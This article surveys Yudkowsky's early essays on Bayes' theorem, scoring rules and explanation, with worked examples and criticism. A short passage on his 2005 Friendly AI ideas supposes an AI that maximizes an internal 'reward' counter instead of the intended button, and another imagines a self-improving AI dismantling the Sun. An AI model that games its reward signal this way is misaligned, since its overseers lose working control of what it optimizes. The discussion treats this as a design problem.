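# Eliezer Yudkowsky's rationality essays of 2003 to 2006

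## How the essays began, and the lesson in Bayes' theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who also writes about rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs. Between 2003 and 2006 he published four essays on rationality on his own website: "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem" (2003), "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", "The Simple Truth" and "Twelve Virtues of Rationality". He wrote them before he began blogging at the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. All four essays treat a belief as a prediction about what a person will observe. They hold that evidence should change a belief by a definite amount, given by probability theory, and that a good explanation rules things out.

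In 2002 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had taught himself the field and often discussed it on mailing lists and in chat rooms. One of his favourite topics was Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, which he called "the secret of the universe". That October another list member was puzzling over how the world divides into Bayesians and non-Bayesians. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: Jaynes on Bayes' Theorem* that there were no non-Bayesians, only people who did not understand how they were using the theorem.

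Yudkowsky told the story of the first essay in a later blog post, *Double Illusion of Transparency*. In December 2002 he was arguing in a chat channel that words are a disguised form of Bayesian inference. One listener, who had been enthusiastically repeating the line about the secret of the universe, could not follow. In a private chat, Yudkowsky explained the prerequisites, then the prerequisites of those, until he reached Bayes' theorem itself. The man did not know how to update the probability that a fruit is a banana after seeing that it is yellow. He kept confusing the probability that a yellow fruit is a banana with the probability that a banana is yellow.

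Yudkowsky realized that he had been mistaking repetition for understanding. He also now thought that nobody had picked up his ideas about AI because they rested on foundations he had worked out years before and never taught. The online introductions he could find stated Bayes' theorem and defined its terms without explaining why it mattered. E. T. Jaynes, the physicist whose work on the subject he most admired, used calculus. So Yudkowsky discarded everything he had written before 2003 and started over.

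He had another reason for doing so. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) he says that Jaynes's book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* changed his mind about what probability is. He had thought of it as a clever tool, but came to see it as a set of laws. A reasoner may have to approximate these laws, but always loses some accuracy by doing so. His old theories of AI did not meet that standard, and he dropped them. He adds that he has trouble remembering the order in which things happened.

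The mailing-list archives support that caution, because the core of the essay appears there before the December chat. On 29 August 2002, in a post titled *Re: Bayesian Pop Quiz*, Yudkowsky included an excerpt from a work in progress that he was not sure he would ever finish. It describes a cancer test that misses 2% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, in a population where 1% have cancer, so a positive result means a 9% chance of cancer. The excerpt already contains the essay's main image, in which the test result *slides* the probability along from its starting point instead of replacing it. The chat probably gave him a reason to finish the work.

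The finished "Intuitive Explanation" dates from the first half of 2003. Yudkowsky worked through one of its puzzles in the same words in *Re: MATH: Bayesian story problem* on 25 March. On 8 July, Fabulich (2003) quoted him in *Re: More Hard Problems Using Bayes' Theorem, Please* telling someone to read the essay from start to finish. The Technical Explanation was circulating by 21 January 2005, when Yudkowsky (2005) warned in *Technical definitions of FAI* that his post would make no sense to anyone who had not read it.

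"The Simple Truth" and the Virtues are harder to date. The web page of "The Simple Truth" has a 2008 copyright line, but the essay is older. Yudkowsky recommends both in the reading list at the end of the Bayes essay, on a page with a last-updated date of 4 June 2006. That date is not conclusive, because a later copy of the page has a much newer notice at the top but the same date at the bottom. Reposted copies date the Bayes essay, the Technical Explanation and the Virtues to 1 January of 2003, 2005 and 2006 respectively, but those dates look like placeholders for the year. Mid-2006 is a reasonable latest date for "The Simple Truth" and the Virtues.

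### The mammography problem

The Bayes essay gives the formula only after the reader has done the calculation several times. It opens with a problem about breast cancer screening. In the problem, 1% of forty-year-old women who come for routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of the women who don't. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

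The correct answer is 7.8%, but most people say 70% or 80%. In a group of 10,000 women, 100 would have cancer, and 80 of those would test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer would also test positive. So of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive, only 80, or 7.8%, would have cancer.

The 1% is the *prior probability*, which is how likely the claim is before this evidence. The 7.8% is the *posterior probability*, which is how likely it is afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks people usually go wrong by replacing the prior with the 80%. He tries to break the habit with extreme cases. Suppose only one woman in a million had the disease, and the test caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy women. A woman who tested positive would then have about a 1 in 125,000 chance of cancer (he rounds it to 1 in 100,000). If instead all but one woman in a million had the disease,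 the same mistake would imply that a positive result lowered a patient's chance of cancer to 80%, which is absurd.

The rate of false alarms matters just as much. If the test wrongly flagged only one healthy woman in a million, a positive result would mean a 99.988% chance of cancer, although the test would catch no more cancers than before. A test that comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 80% of women without it gives the doctor no information. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and 7,920 without it would test positive, and 80 out of 8,000 is 1%, the same as before the test. If the prior is P and both rates are M, the posterior is PM / [PM + (1 – P)M], which simplifies to P. Tossing a coin is a test of this kind, and so is adding two and two to see whether the answer is four, which comes back "positive" for every woman, with or without cancer.

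The same counts lead to a rule that Yudkowsky calls *conservation of probability*. The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal the prior. A mammogram comes back positive 10.3% of the time, which raises the probability of cancer to 7.8%, and negative 89.7% of the time, which lowers it to 0.22%. The weighted average is 7.8% × 10.3% + 0.22% × 89.7% = 1%, which is the prior. The first product is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive (0.8%), and the second is the share who have cancer and test negative (0.2%), so their sum must be the share who have cancer.

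It follows that nobody can expect, on average, to become more confident by running a test. A small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. Yudkowsky gives the example of an imaginary test that never comes back positive for women with cancer but does for 9.6% of healthy women. A positive result proves that the patient is healthy, so a negative result raises her chance of cancer slightly, from 1% to about 1.1%.

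Yudkowsky says he explains all this slowly because people, including doctors, are bad at it. He reports that only about 15% of doctors solve the mammography problem when it is stated in percentages, citing Casscells and colleagues (1978), Eddy (1982), and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995). Success rises to 46% with *natural frequencies*, which are counts that incorporate the prior: 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, 80 of those 100 test positive, and so do 950 of the other 9,900. Separate counts per thousand women in each group (800 of 1,000 with cancer test positive, as do 96 of 1,000 without) help less, because the reader still has to work out how big the two groups are.

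Yudkowsky introduces both percentages as results for doctors, but when he returns to the 1995 study later in the essay, he writes only of "subjects" and "people". It is therefore safer to read the percentages as rates among people who attempted such problems than as rates among doctors. He also thought that natural frequencies were only a partial remedy. Half of the readers still answered incorrectly, which he considered far too many when real patients were involved.

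### Adding up evidence

The *likelihood ratio* is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives, and it measures how strongly a positive result counts. For the mammogram it is 80/9.6, or 25 to 3. The ratio is convenient because multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose a patient tests positive on the mammogram and on two further tests, with likelihood ratios of 18 to 1 and 7 to 2. Whatever the order of the tests, her odds are then 1 × 25 × 18 × 7 to 99 × 3 × 1 × 2, or 3,150 to 594, which is a probability of 84%.

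Yudkowsky takes a further simplification from Jaynes, who proposed measuring evidence in decibels, as engineers measure sound. The number of decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the calculation becomes a short sum.

| | Ratio | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of cancer | 1 : 99 | –20 |
| Mammogram positive | 25 : 3 | +9 |
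| Second test positive | 18 : 1 | +13 |
| Third test positive | 7 : 2 | +5 |
| Posterior odds | about 5 : 1 | +7 |

Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of about 83%. The difference from 84% is rounding.

The shortcut works only if the result of one test doesn't change the chance of passing another, both among women with cancer and among healthy women. If a harmless cyst can cause a false positive on all three tests, adding up the decibels counts the same evidence three times. Yudkowsky states this assumption and admits that he knows of no real test independent of mammography, so he makes one up.

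He also warns that the likelihood ratio for a positive result does not fully describe a test. A test that catches 8% of cancers with 0.96% false alarms has the same ratio as the mammogram, but it misses 92% of cancers, so a negative result is only weak evidence against cancer. Describing a test and its prior takes three numbers, and any three will do if none of them follows from the other two. Yudkowsky gave an example in a puzzle he posted in March 2003, about a barrel of plastic eggs, some with pearls inside. Of all the eggs, 40% are blue and the rest red; 5/13 of the pearl eggs are blue; 20% of all the eggs are red and empty. So 40% are red with pearls, and since these make up 8/13 of the pearl eggs, 65% of all eggs have pearls. That leaves 25% that are blue with pearls, so the chance that a blue egg has a pearl is 25/40, or 5/8.

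People can also underreact to evidence. In another of the essay's problems, there are two bags of red and blue poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue, and a coin toss decides which one is used. Someone draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip cancels one red, which leaves four reds. The odds are therefore 2,401 to 81, a probability of about 97%. According to Yudkowsky, Phillips and Edwards found in 1966 that most people say 70% to 80%. Because people react far too strongly to the mammogram and far too weakly to the chips, a general instruction to be more cautious or bolder would not help them, and they need to know how much a given piece of evidence is worth.

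Only after all this does the formula appear, as a description of what the reader has been doing. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(E|H) for the probability of E if H is true:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of seeing the evidence. It is the probability that the claim is true and the evidence appears, P(E|H) × P(H), plus the probability that the claim is false and the evidence appears anyway.

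In the screening problem, the numerator is the share of screened women who have cancer and test positive (80 women), and the denominator is the share who test positive (1,030 women). The mistake about the yellow fruit was to confuse P(H|E) with P(E|H). Yudkowsky points out that the two usually run in different directions, since cancer causes positive mammograms but the doctor reasons from the mammogram back to the cancer.

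### Science as a special case

No statistician of any school would dispute the essay up to this point. But it ends with a much bigger claim, that experimental evidence *is* Bayesian evidence and that the scientific method is turning out to be a special case of Bayes' theorem. Yudkowsky's main example is the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a scientific theory but never confirm it.

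In Bayesian terms, a theory that makes a definite prediction gives some result X a probability close to 1. If X fails to appear, the theory becomes much less probable. If X does appear, the theory gains only to the extent that X would have been unlikely otherwise, and other theories may predict X just as well. Newton's theory of gravity made a great many successful predictions, but Einstein's made almost all of the same ones. Now suppose a result occurs that has a probability of 0.0001% if a theory is true and 1% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 10,000, or –40 decibels. Falsification is therefore usually much stronger than confirmation, but both are matters of degree and obey the same rule. Yudkowsky thinks Popper was wrong on this point.

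Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable follows from conservation of probability. If seeing X would raise the probability of a theory, then failing to see X must lower it. Someone who counts both outcomes in favour of a theory has made an arithmetic mistake. This is probably the best part of the argument, because it shows that what looks like a rule of good conduct for scientists can be proved.

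The figure of –40 decibels is less certain. Yudkowsky writes that we can never be sure a successful prediction confirms a theory, because we can't survey all the alternatives and so don't know how probable the result would be if the theory were false. But the 1% in his example of falsification is also the probability of a result if the theory is false. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about 0.0001% if the coin is fair, yet nobody concludes from the sequence that the coin is unfair. A result that is improbable under a theory counts against it only if the result would be more probable under some alternative, and someone has to estimate how much more.

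### Priors, and theories nobody has thought of

The formula also requires a prior, and Yudkowsky mostly jokes about where priors come from. He says that a scientific association sets them by annual vote, or that people download them from a file-sharing service. When asked where they originally come from, he replies, "Never ask that question." He then says seriously that priors are true or false like anything else, and that one can check them. If a doctor thinks that 920 women in 10,000 have breast cancer and the real number is 100, the doctor's prior is wrong.

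That works for a disease, where someone can count cases. It is much less clear what one would count to find the prior probability of general relativity. In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: Fun With Bayes' Theorem*, Yudkowsky gave a more modest defence. He argued that a problem is not well defined until someone specifies *some* priors, so it is better to state them openly and let others challenge them. Bayesians usually add that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. If two people start at 1% and 10% and both see the three positive tests from the table, they end up at 84% and 98%. A second batch of equal strength would put both above 99.9%. But this only works if they agree on the likelihood ratios and the true answer is among the possibilities they are considering.

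The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, challenge the last of these conditions. They think that Bayesian methods are valuable but that the usual philosophy behind them is mostly wrong. According to that philosophy, a scientist lists the candidate theories, gives each a prior, and updates these probabilities as data come in. The theorems showing that this process converges on the truth assume that the true theory is on the list. In social science, they argue, it never is, because every model in use is false and there are always others that nobody has thought of. Adding "none of the above" to the list does not solve this, because nobody knows how probable the data are under that entry, and the other posteriors depend heavily on the answer. Updating alone will settle on whichever listed models come closest to predicting the data,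 and these may still be badly wrong about what the scientist wants to know.

In their own study of income and voting in the United States, they first fitted a model in which states could be more or less Republican but income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that the model did not fit the survey data. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that either model was true. Instead, they checked a model's implications against the data and replaced it when it failed, which is close to what Popper recommended. They also treat the prior as an assumption to test, which need not express anyone's real beliefs.

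Gelman and Shalizi themselves mention one possible Bayesian reply, that model checking might, with care, fit into the inductive picture. A statistician who sees a bad fit worries because she suspects that some other model, not yet written down, would have made the data less surprising. She is comparing likelihoods, though she has only a vague idea of the second model. Yudkowsky's essay suggests a further reply. He compares Bayes' theorem to thermodynamics, which limits how much work anyone can get out of a difference in temperature. Engineers judge real engines by that limit even though the engines fall short of it.

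I think this is enough to defend the theorem as a standard.

Bayes' theorem is not enough to support the claim that the scientific method is a special case of it. The theorem can be applied only after someone has written down the hypotheses, and a large part of science is noticing that none of the current ones is adequate. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew around 1900 that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to compare it with. They count Jaynes as an influence on their own view because he showed how much we can learn when a model fails. That is awkward for Yudkowsky, whose chief authority is Jaynes. Gelman himself considers their alternative underdeveloped, according to a contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019).

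Part of the trouble is that "Bayesian" has several meanings, and the essay moves between them. In July 2003, in a second post titled *Re: More Hard Problems Using Bayes' Theorem, Please*, Yudkowsky explained that psychologists who study errors of judgment use "the Bayesian answer" to mean the correct answer, whatever the word means to statisticians. Mammography problems are Bayesian in that sense, and people can solve them without adopting a philosophy of science. A reader made much the same complaint under Yudkowsky's later blog post *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, saying that the rule is only a tool, that frequentists use it too, and that the essay never discusses probability as a degree of belief. Yudkowsky agreed and answered that if he were rewriting the essay, he would call it "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Rule". He had expected that once people understood a single update,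 the rest of the Bayesian outlook would follow by itself.

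## What counts as an explanation

The Bayes essay explained how to revise a probability. Its sequel, Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), uses the same arithmetic to judge explanations. It opens with a story from a collection of science jokes. Before her physics students come in, a teacher turns round a square metal plate that has been standing next to a hot radiator. The students touch the plate and find that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. She asks them to write down why. Some suggest convection currents in the air, others strange patterns of metal in the plate, and nobody writes that it seems impossible.

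The students thought they were doing physics because they were using words from physics. Someone who knew the equation for the diffusion of heat could have measured the plate at several points and worked out roughly when the teacher had turned it. Yudkowsky usually draws the moral that a good reasoner is more confused by fiction than by reality. Students who can explain a cool near side as easily as a warm one don't know anything about heated plates. In the rest of the essay, he tries to express this complaint as a calculation.

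### Scoring a prediction

Yudkowsky imagines a light that flashes red, green or blue each time someone presses a button. A player divides 100% of *probability mass* among the three colours, so putting more on blue means taking some from red or green. To encourage careful predictions, an experimenter treats the probabilities as bets of play money and pays real money according to the bet on the colour that flashes.

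The simplest rule pays players the amount they bet on the colour that comes up, but this rewards dishonesty. Suppose red comes up 60% of the time and the two other colours 20% each. A player who divides a dollar in those proportions earns 44 cents a round on average, while one who puts the whole dollar on red earns 60 cents. Under a *proper scoring rule*, players do best on average by stating their real probabilities.

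Yudkowsky's first example of a proper rule contains a slip. The experimenter pays a dollar minus the squared error of the bet on the winning colour, so a bet of 0.3 on the winner earns 1 − 0.7², or 51 cents. This rule is proper with two colours, as his footnote for readers with calculus shows, but not with three, as a reader worked out in *Question on math in "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation"*. If the true odds are 50/30/20, honest bets earn 60 cents on average, but the best bets are about 61/35/3, which earn 61.3 cents. The payment doesn't depend on how the player divided the rest of the money among the losing colours, so the player can earn more on average by moving money away from the least likely colour. This problem doesn't arise with two colours, because the bet on the winner determines the bet on the loser.

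The standard remedy is the full Brier score, which *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) defines as the squared error on the winner plus the square of every losing bet. It is a penalty, so lower is better. In the same example, the honest player's average penalty is 0.62 and the 61/35/3 player's is 0.66.

The slip does little harm, because Yudkowsky drops squared errors at once. He wants a rule that gives the same total whether the experimenter scores two flashes separately or as one combined event. Say a player gives green a 60% chance on the first flash, and then, after seeing green, gives blue a 25% chance on the second. The player has implicitly given "green, then blue" a probability of 60% × 25% = 15%. The requirement is therefore:

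Score(15%) = Score(60%) + Score(25%)

The same must hold for every other pair of probabilities, so the score has to turn multiplication into addition. Only a logarithm does that, leaving aside some pathological functions. In decibels, the two predictions score –2.2 and –6.0, and the joint prediction scores –8.2. Squared error fails the test because two predictions of 50% have errors of 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total, but the joint prediction of 25% has an error of 0.5625.

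The logarithmic score is also proper. Dawid and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that, with more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The experimenter with the coloured lights already scored only the winning bet, so Yudkowsky could have reached the logarithm more directly by requiring a proper rule.

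The requirement about combined events also means that a player's logarithmic scores add up to the logarithm of the probability that the player assigned to the whole series of results. Bayes' theorem uses the same quantity to compare hypotheses, so keeping score and weighing evidence become one calculation. A statistician might still prefer the Brier score for some jobs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, recommends the logarithm when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it punishes misplaced certainty harshly. Someone who gives an event a probability of zero and then sees it happen scores minus infinity.

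Yudkowsky illustrates this with a mock religion called Bayesianity. After a person dies, the mathematician Laplace multiplies together the probabilities they assigned to everything that happened in their life. A believer who gives each sunrise a 99.9% chance loses about 30% of the product every year, even if the Sun always rises. At 99.999%, the loss over seventy years is only 23%. But certainty is a mortal sin in this religion, because one failed sunrise would reduce the product to zero.

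Yudkowsky supposes that an AI in someone's basement might improve itself to superintelligence and take the Sun apart one morning. A believer who had given the sunrise a 99.999% chance the night before would lose 50 decibels. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of this happening within ten years, spread evenly over the nights, should give each sunrise a 99.98% chance, because 0.9998 multiplied by itself about 3,650 times is roughly a half. Yudkowsky uses the example as an illustration, not a forecast, to show that believers can't improve their scores by being modest or bold. They can only work out what they really expect and state that number.

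### Calibration and discrimination

Yudkowsky wants "98% certain" to mean that a person would be wrong on about two in a hundred similar questions, whereas people who say it usually mean that they feel almost sure. He calls the match between stated confidence and actual success *calibration*. Underconfidence is also poor calibration. Someone who says 98% a thousand times and is wrong only five times should have said 99.5%.

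A person who knows nothing can be well calibrated by tossing a coin to answer every yes-or-no question and claiming 50% confidence. This person lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give true answers higher probabilities than false ones. Yudkowsky compares several people answering the same ten questions.

| | Probability given to all ten answers | Score in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 1/1024, about 0.1% | –30.1 |
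| Says 90%, right 8 times | about 0.4% | –23.7 |
| Says 80%, right 8 times | about 0.7% | –21.7 |
| Says 99%, right 10 times | about 90% | –0.4 |

The person who says 90% and is right eight times is overconfident, but still beats the coin-tosser. One more wrong answer would reverse that, lowering this person's probability to about 0.05%, half the coin-tosser's.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than low accuracy. If someone says "a million to one" and is right nine times out of ten, listeners can translate it as "nine to one". But translating the odds can't raise ninety right answers out of a hundred to ninety-five. That takes better evidence or more skill in using it. Yudkowsky concludes that rationality can't consist of humbly confessing ignorance, because a good scoring rule rewards people for being confident and right.

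### Precise theories and vague ones

He then applies the scoring rule to theories. Suppose an experiment produces a whole number from 0 to 99, such as the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. One theory assigns a 90% chance to the number 51. A vaguer theory spreads the 90% evenly over the fifties, or 9% for each number. Someone with no idea what the result will be assigns 1% to every number.

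Suppose a precise theory gives 90% probability to a price ending in 51, while a vague theory spreads 90% evenly over endings from 50 to 59. If the price ends in 51, both theories have made a successful prediction at 90% confidence. But the precise theory gave the actual result ten times the probability, so the evidence favours it by 10 to 1. The vague theory would need 900% of probability mass to get as much credit for every number in the fifties. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why scientists admire bold theories. A theory that allows fewer outcomes can give more probability to each of them.

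A more precise theory also starts with a lower prior probability, because there are more theories of that kind to choose from. Yudkowsky starts with a 50% chance that the price could be anything, a 25% chance that it stays within some group of ten, and a 25% chance that it repeats the same number each time. There are ten groups and a hundred single numbers, so each group gets 2.5% and each number gets 0.25%. The prior odds for "51", "the fifties" and ignorance are therefore 1:10:200.

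| | "51" | "The fifties" | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| After one 51 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| After two 51s | 810 | 81 | 20 |

After the first 51, ignorance is still the most probable. After the second, the precise theory has an 89% chance, the vague theory 9% and ignorance 2%, if these are the only three possibilities. If the three results are instead 52, 51 and 58, the vague theory ends up with about 97%, because the precise theory gave 52 and 58 only 0.1% each. A theory can even do worse than ignorance, for example by giving a 90% chance to numbers below ten.

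The same reasoning stops people from inventing a theory to fit the data. After ten coin tosses, someone might propose that a trickster fixed the coin to produce exactly that sequence. This theory makes the result about a thousand times more likely than a fair coin does. But if there was a 1% chance that the coin was fixed, that 1% must be divided among 1,024 possible sequences. The two factors cancel, and the chance of a fixed coin is still about 1%. The odds shift to about 10 to 1 in favour of a fixed coin only if the same ten tosses come up again.

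The students at the radiator looked at the result and then asked whether an explanation seemed to fit, instead of dividing up probability in advance. An explanation can seem to fit any number of results when it is judged this way. Yudkowsky takes another example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison as proof. Someone watching a single trial would see only one of these behaviors, and it might look like good evidence. Spee had seen enough trials to know that the opposite behavior would also have been taken as proof of guilt, which violates conservation of probability.

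Yudkowsky also borrows an example from the astronomer Carl Sagan, about a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. Visitors see nothing, so he says it is invisible. When they propose to test the air for carbon dioxide, he says the dragon doesn't breathe, and when they bring flour to throw over it, he says flour passes through it. Sagan's point was that people who defend a bad theory have to keep making excuses for it. Yudkowsky adds that the man must know in advance which excuses he will need. He may sincerely say that he believes in the dragon, but he expects to see the same things the sceptics do.

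Scientists write down their predictions before they look at the data, because people who already know the answer find it hard to calculate honestly. Yudkowsky calls this a moral custom of science. Probability theory does not require it, because a hypothesis gives the data the same probability whether anyone calculated it before or after the experiment. Newton's theory, for example, mostly explained orbits and tides that astronomers already knew in detail, and scientists had accepted it long before it led them to Neptune in 1846.

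In Yudkowsky's sense, a technical theory concentrates its probability on a few outcomes. Anyone can calculate how technical a theory about a bag of walnuts is, but not how technical the students' remarks about convection are, because those remarks don't assign probabilities to temperatures. Yudkowsky admits that it might take a superhuman intelligence to work out exactly how vague a vague theory is. His definition therefore sets a standard for ordinary explanations, but people can seldom use it to measure them.

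### Darwin against Kelvin

Yudkowsky then says that this standard is too strict. In the nineteenth century, the theory of evolution by natural selection made no quantitative predictions. Darwin had observed most of the facts before he thought of the theory, and nobody knew how heredity worked. The theory also conflicted with the physics of the time. Evolution seemed to need at least hundreds of millions of years, but physicists calculated that the Sun could have burned for only about 3,000 years on chemical energy or 40 million on gravitational energy. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, thought this was enough to refute natural selection.

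Kelvin was wrong because the Sun runs on nuclear reactions that nobody had yet discovered. Yudkowsky calls a theory like Darwin's *semitechnical*, meaning that its predictions are loose but better than ignorance. Such a theory can still do well under the scoring rule. If it gives 80% probability to its answers to yes-or-no questions, and 80% of them are right, it gains about 0.8 decibels per question over a coin toss. After a hundred questions, the odds have shifted in its favour by a factor of more than 200 million.

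It is less clear what a scientist in Kelvin's day should have done. Yudkowsky says that when two theories both have overwhelming support, someone must be misapplying one of them. That is sensible, but it doesn't identify which one, and he concedes that the gap in solar physics is obvious only in hindsight. He also admits that loose theories are easy to misuse. As late as the 1960s, many biologists wrote that animals limit their breeding for the good of the species, a mistake the best theorists of the time avoided.

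Yudkowsky kept the strict standard for AI. He used "Friendly" to mean an AI that reliably benefits humanity. In the January 2005 mailing-list post that presupposes the essay, he wrote that being sure an AI is Friendly would require an accurate technical model of it that puts essentially all of its probability on friendly outcomes. The model could leave the AI's exact actions uncertain, as long as all the possible ones were acceptable. He wanted the calculation to include even the chance of a faulty transistor.

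To get this assurance, he proposed finding a property that an AI would provably keep while rewriting its own code, and having the AI verify the proof. He saw that a successful proof could still be useless. For example, a programmer might prove that an AI will always maximize its "reward channel", meaning a button that people press, but the AI might take the phrase to mean a counter inside itself. So he also wanted the AI to check, perhaps with 90% confidence, whether the property matched what its programmers had intended, and wrote that he was still trying to figure out how. The last of the four problems on his list was to "intend something good".

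### Mysterious answers

Since most scientific controversies are about semitechnical theories, or nonsense that resembles them, Yudkowsky needs a way to tell the two apart. He offers some warning signs, while cautioning readers not to use them as a checklist for dismissing theories they dislike. His main examples are phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things, and *élan vital*, a life force that supposedly set living matter apart from dead matter. He calls these "mysterious answers to mysterious questions" and gives four marks of them:

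1. The answer stops people from being curious without changing what they expect to see.
2. It has no moving parts. It names a substance or force but doesn't describe a mechanism.
3. Its supporters are proud of their ignorance and insist that ordinary science can't deal with the subject.
4. The phenomenon is as mysterious after the answer as it was before.

Kelvin is also an example of the third mark, since he wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry". Yudkowsky replies that mystery exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't yet understand. Refusing to explain something further is not a fault in itself, since physicists treat the electromagnetic field as fundamental but have exact equations for what it does.

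Yudkowsky's history is oversimplified, though. He writes that phlogiston theory made no advance predictions and could accommodate anything. A reader commenting on the later LessWrong text of *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* objects that it did predict that things lose mass when they burn, which turned out to be false. Metals, for example, get heavier. The essay's account of vitalism has a similar problem. Yudkowsky reports that Friedrich Wöhler seriously undermined vitalism by making urea, a component of urine, from ordinary chemicals, but the experiment could only have done so if vitalism had ruled out that result. Both theories therefore look more like weak semitechnical theories that failed than like complete ignorance in disguise, and the four marks fit some of their defenders better than the theories themselves.

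Yudkowsky then names a current idea that he thinks is just as empty: *emergence*, the appearance of large-scale behaviour from the interaction of many small parts. He objects to people who say "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as if that explained intelligence, though he accepts models that show how the behaviour of an ant colony emerges from the behaviour of ants. Everything larger than a quark arises from smaller parts, so calling something emergent rules nothing out. He suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the reader learns any less.

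Some philosophers use the word "emergence" more carefully. In 1997 Mark Bedau called a large-scale feature of a system *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the system's parts and their rules, but only by simulating the system step by step. The position of a single planet orbiting a star is not weakly emergent, because a formula gives it for any date. The long-run fate of many patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, probably is. Under this definition, deleting the word changes the meaning, since "intelligence is weakly emergent" implies that no one can predict a mind's behaviour from its neurons without simulating them step by step. This is a real claim because it could be false, but it concerns how hard intelligence is to predict and doesn't explain how intelligence works. Yudkowsky's criticism holds for the careless use of the word, which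 was his main target, but his comparison with magic goes too far.

### The blue tentacle

Near the end, Yudkowsky asks readers how they would explain waking up to find that a working blue tentacle had replaced their left arm. He says that he wouldn't explain it, because it isn't going to happen. Aliens, divine intervention or a hallucination would all "fit", but they would fit a green tentacle or a wooden leg just as well. He holds that "to explain is to anticipate", so a good explanation, if he heard it today, would make him go to bed worried about his arm.

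Several readers have objected that this confuses the question of whether anybody should expect a tentacle tomorrow with the question of what most probably caused one that has already appeared. Answering the second question means comparing explanations with each other, even if all of them were very improbable beforehand. One reader likens this to asking which of two very short people is taller.

Some invented numbers make the objection clearer. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of waking up with severe hallucinations, and a 1 in a billion chance that such hallucinations would include this particular tentacle. The chance of both is 1 in 10 trillion, which is too small to worry about beforehand. But if the chance of growing a real tentacle by ordinary biology is 1 in 10³⁰, then after the event hallucination is 10¹⁷ times more likely. It would be an excellent explanation, even though nobody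 had any reason to anticipate it.

Yudkowsky's own example supports the objectors. He imagines two groups of a million beings each, all with well-calibrated beliefs. In one group, ten wake up with a tentacle because of a hypothesis they had thought improbable, and in the other, a thousand do because of a hypothesis they had thought more likely. He concludes that a tentacle probably has the more plausible kind of cause, and in doing so he compares explanations after the fact. His earlier discussion of coins also supports the objectors, since a fair coin is the best explanation of a random-looking sequence that nobody could have predicted.

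He does have a good reply to anyone who settles for "aliens" or "a hallucination". These answers don't help predict what will happen next, so they leave nearly everything about the tentacle unexplained. Asking whether an argument would have been convincing the day before is also a useful defence against hindsight, and it would have helped the students at the radiator. But the slogan is too strong as a definition of explanation.

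Its second half, "to anticipate is to explain", is weaker still. A falling barometer lets people anticipate a storm but doesn't explain it. A similar objection appears in *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*, a LessWrong discussion of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that treats hypotheses as computer programs. The objection is that a program can output correct predictions without being an explanation. Yudkowsky's scoring rule gives a barometer and a theory of weather the same score if both give the same probabilities for rain. A theory of weather would also have to correctly predict what happens when someone tampers with the barometer.

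## What truth is, and the habits needed to reach it

The essays on Bayes' theorem and on explanation assume that a belief can match the world or fail to match it, and "The Simple Truth" defends that assumption. Yudkowsky had often seen mailing-list discussions break down because one person wrote that something was true and another asked what "true" meant. He imagines a man selling snake oil as a cure for lung cancer. When someone tells the man that a clinical study showed his claim to be untrue, he answers that this notion of truth is quite naive. Yudkowsky wants to restore the naive notion so that people can get back to discussing the snake oil. He defends it through a comic story and leaves readers to work out the argument.

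### Sheep and pebbles

The narrator is a shepherd in an age before formal mathematics. Wolves kill any sheep that stays outside the fold at night, but searching the pastures takes hours and usually turns up nothing. When he gives up early, he finds a dead sheep the next morning about one time in ten. He tries divination sticks, clairvoyance, and looking carefully for reasons to believe all the sheep are in. He keeps losing sheep at the same rate, because none of these methods depends on where the sheep are.

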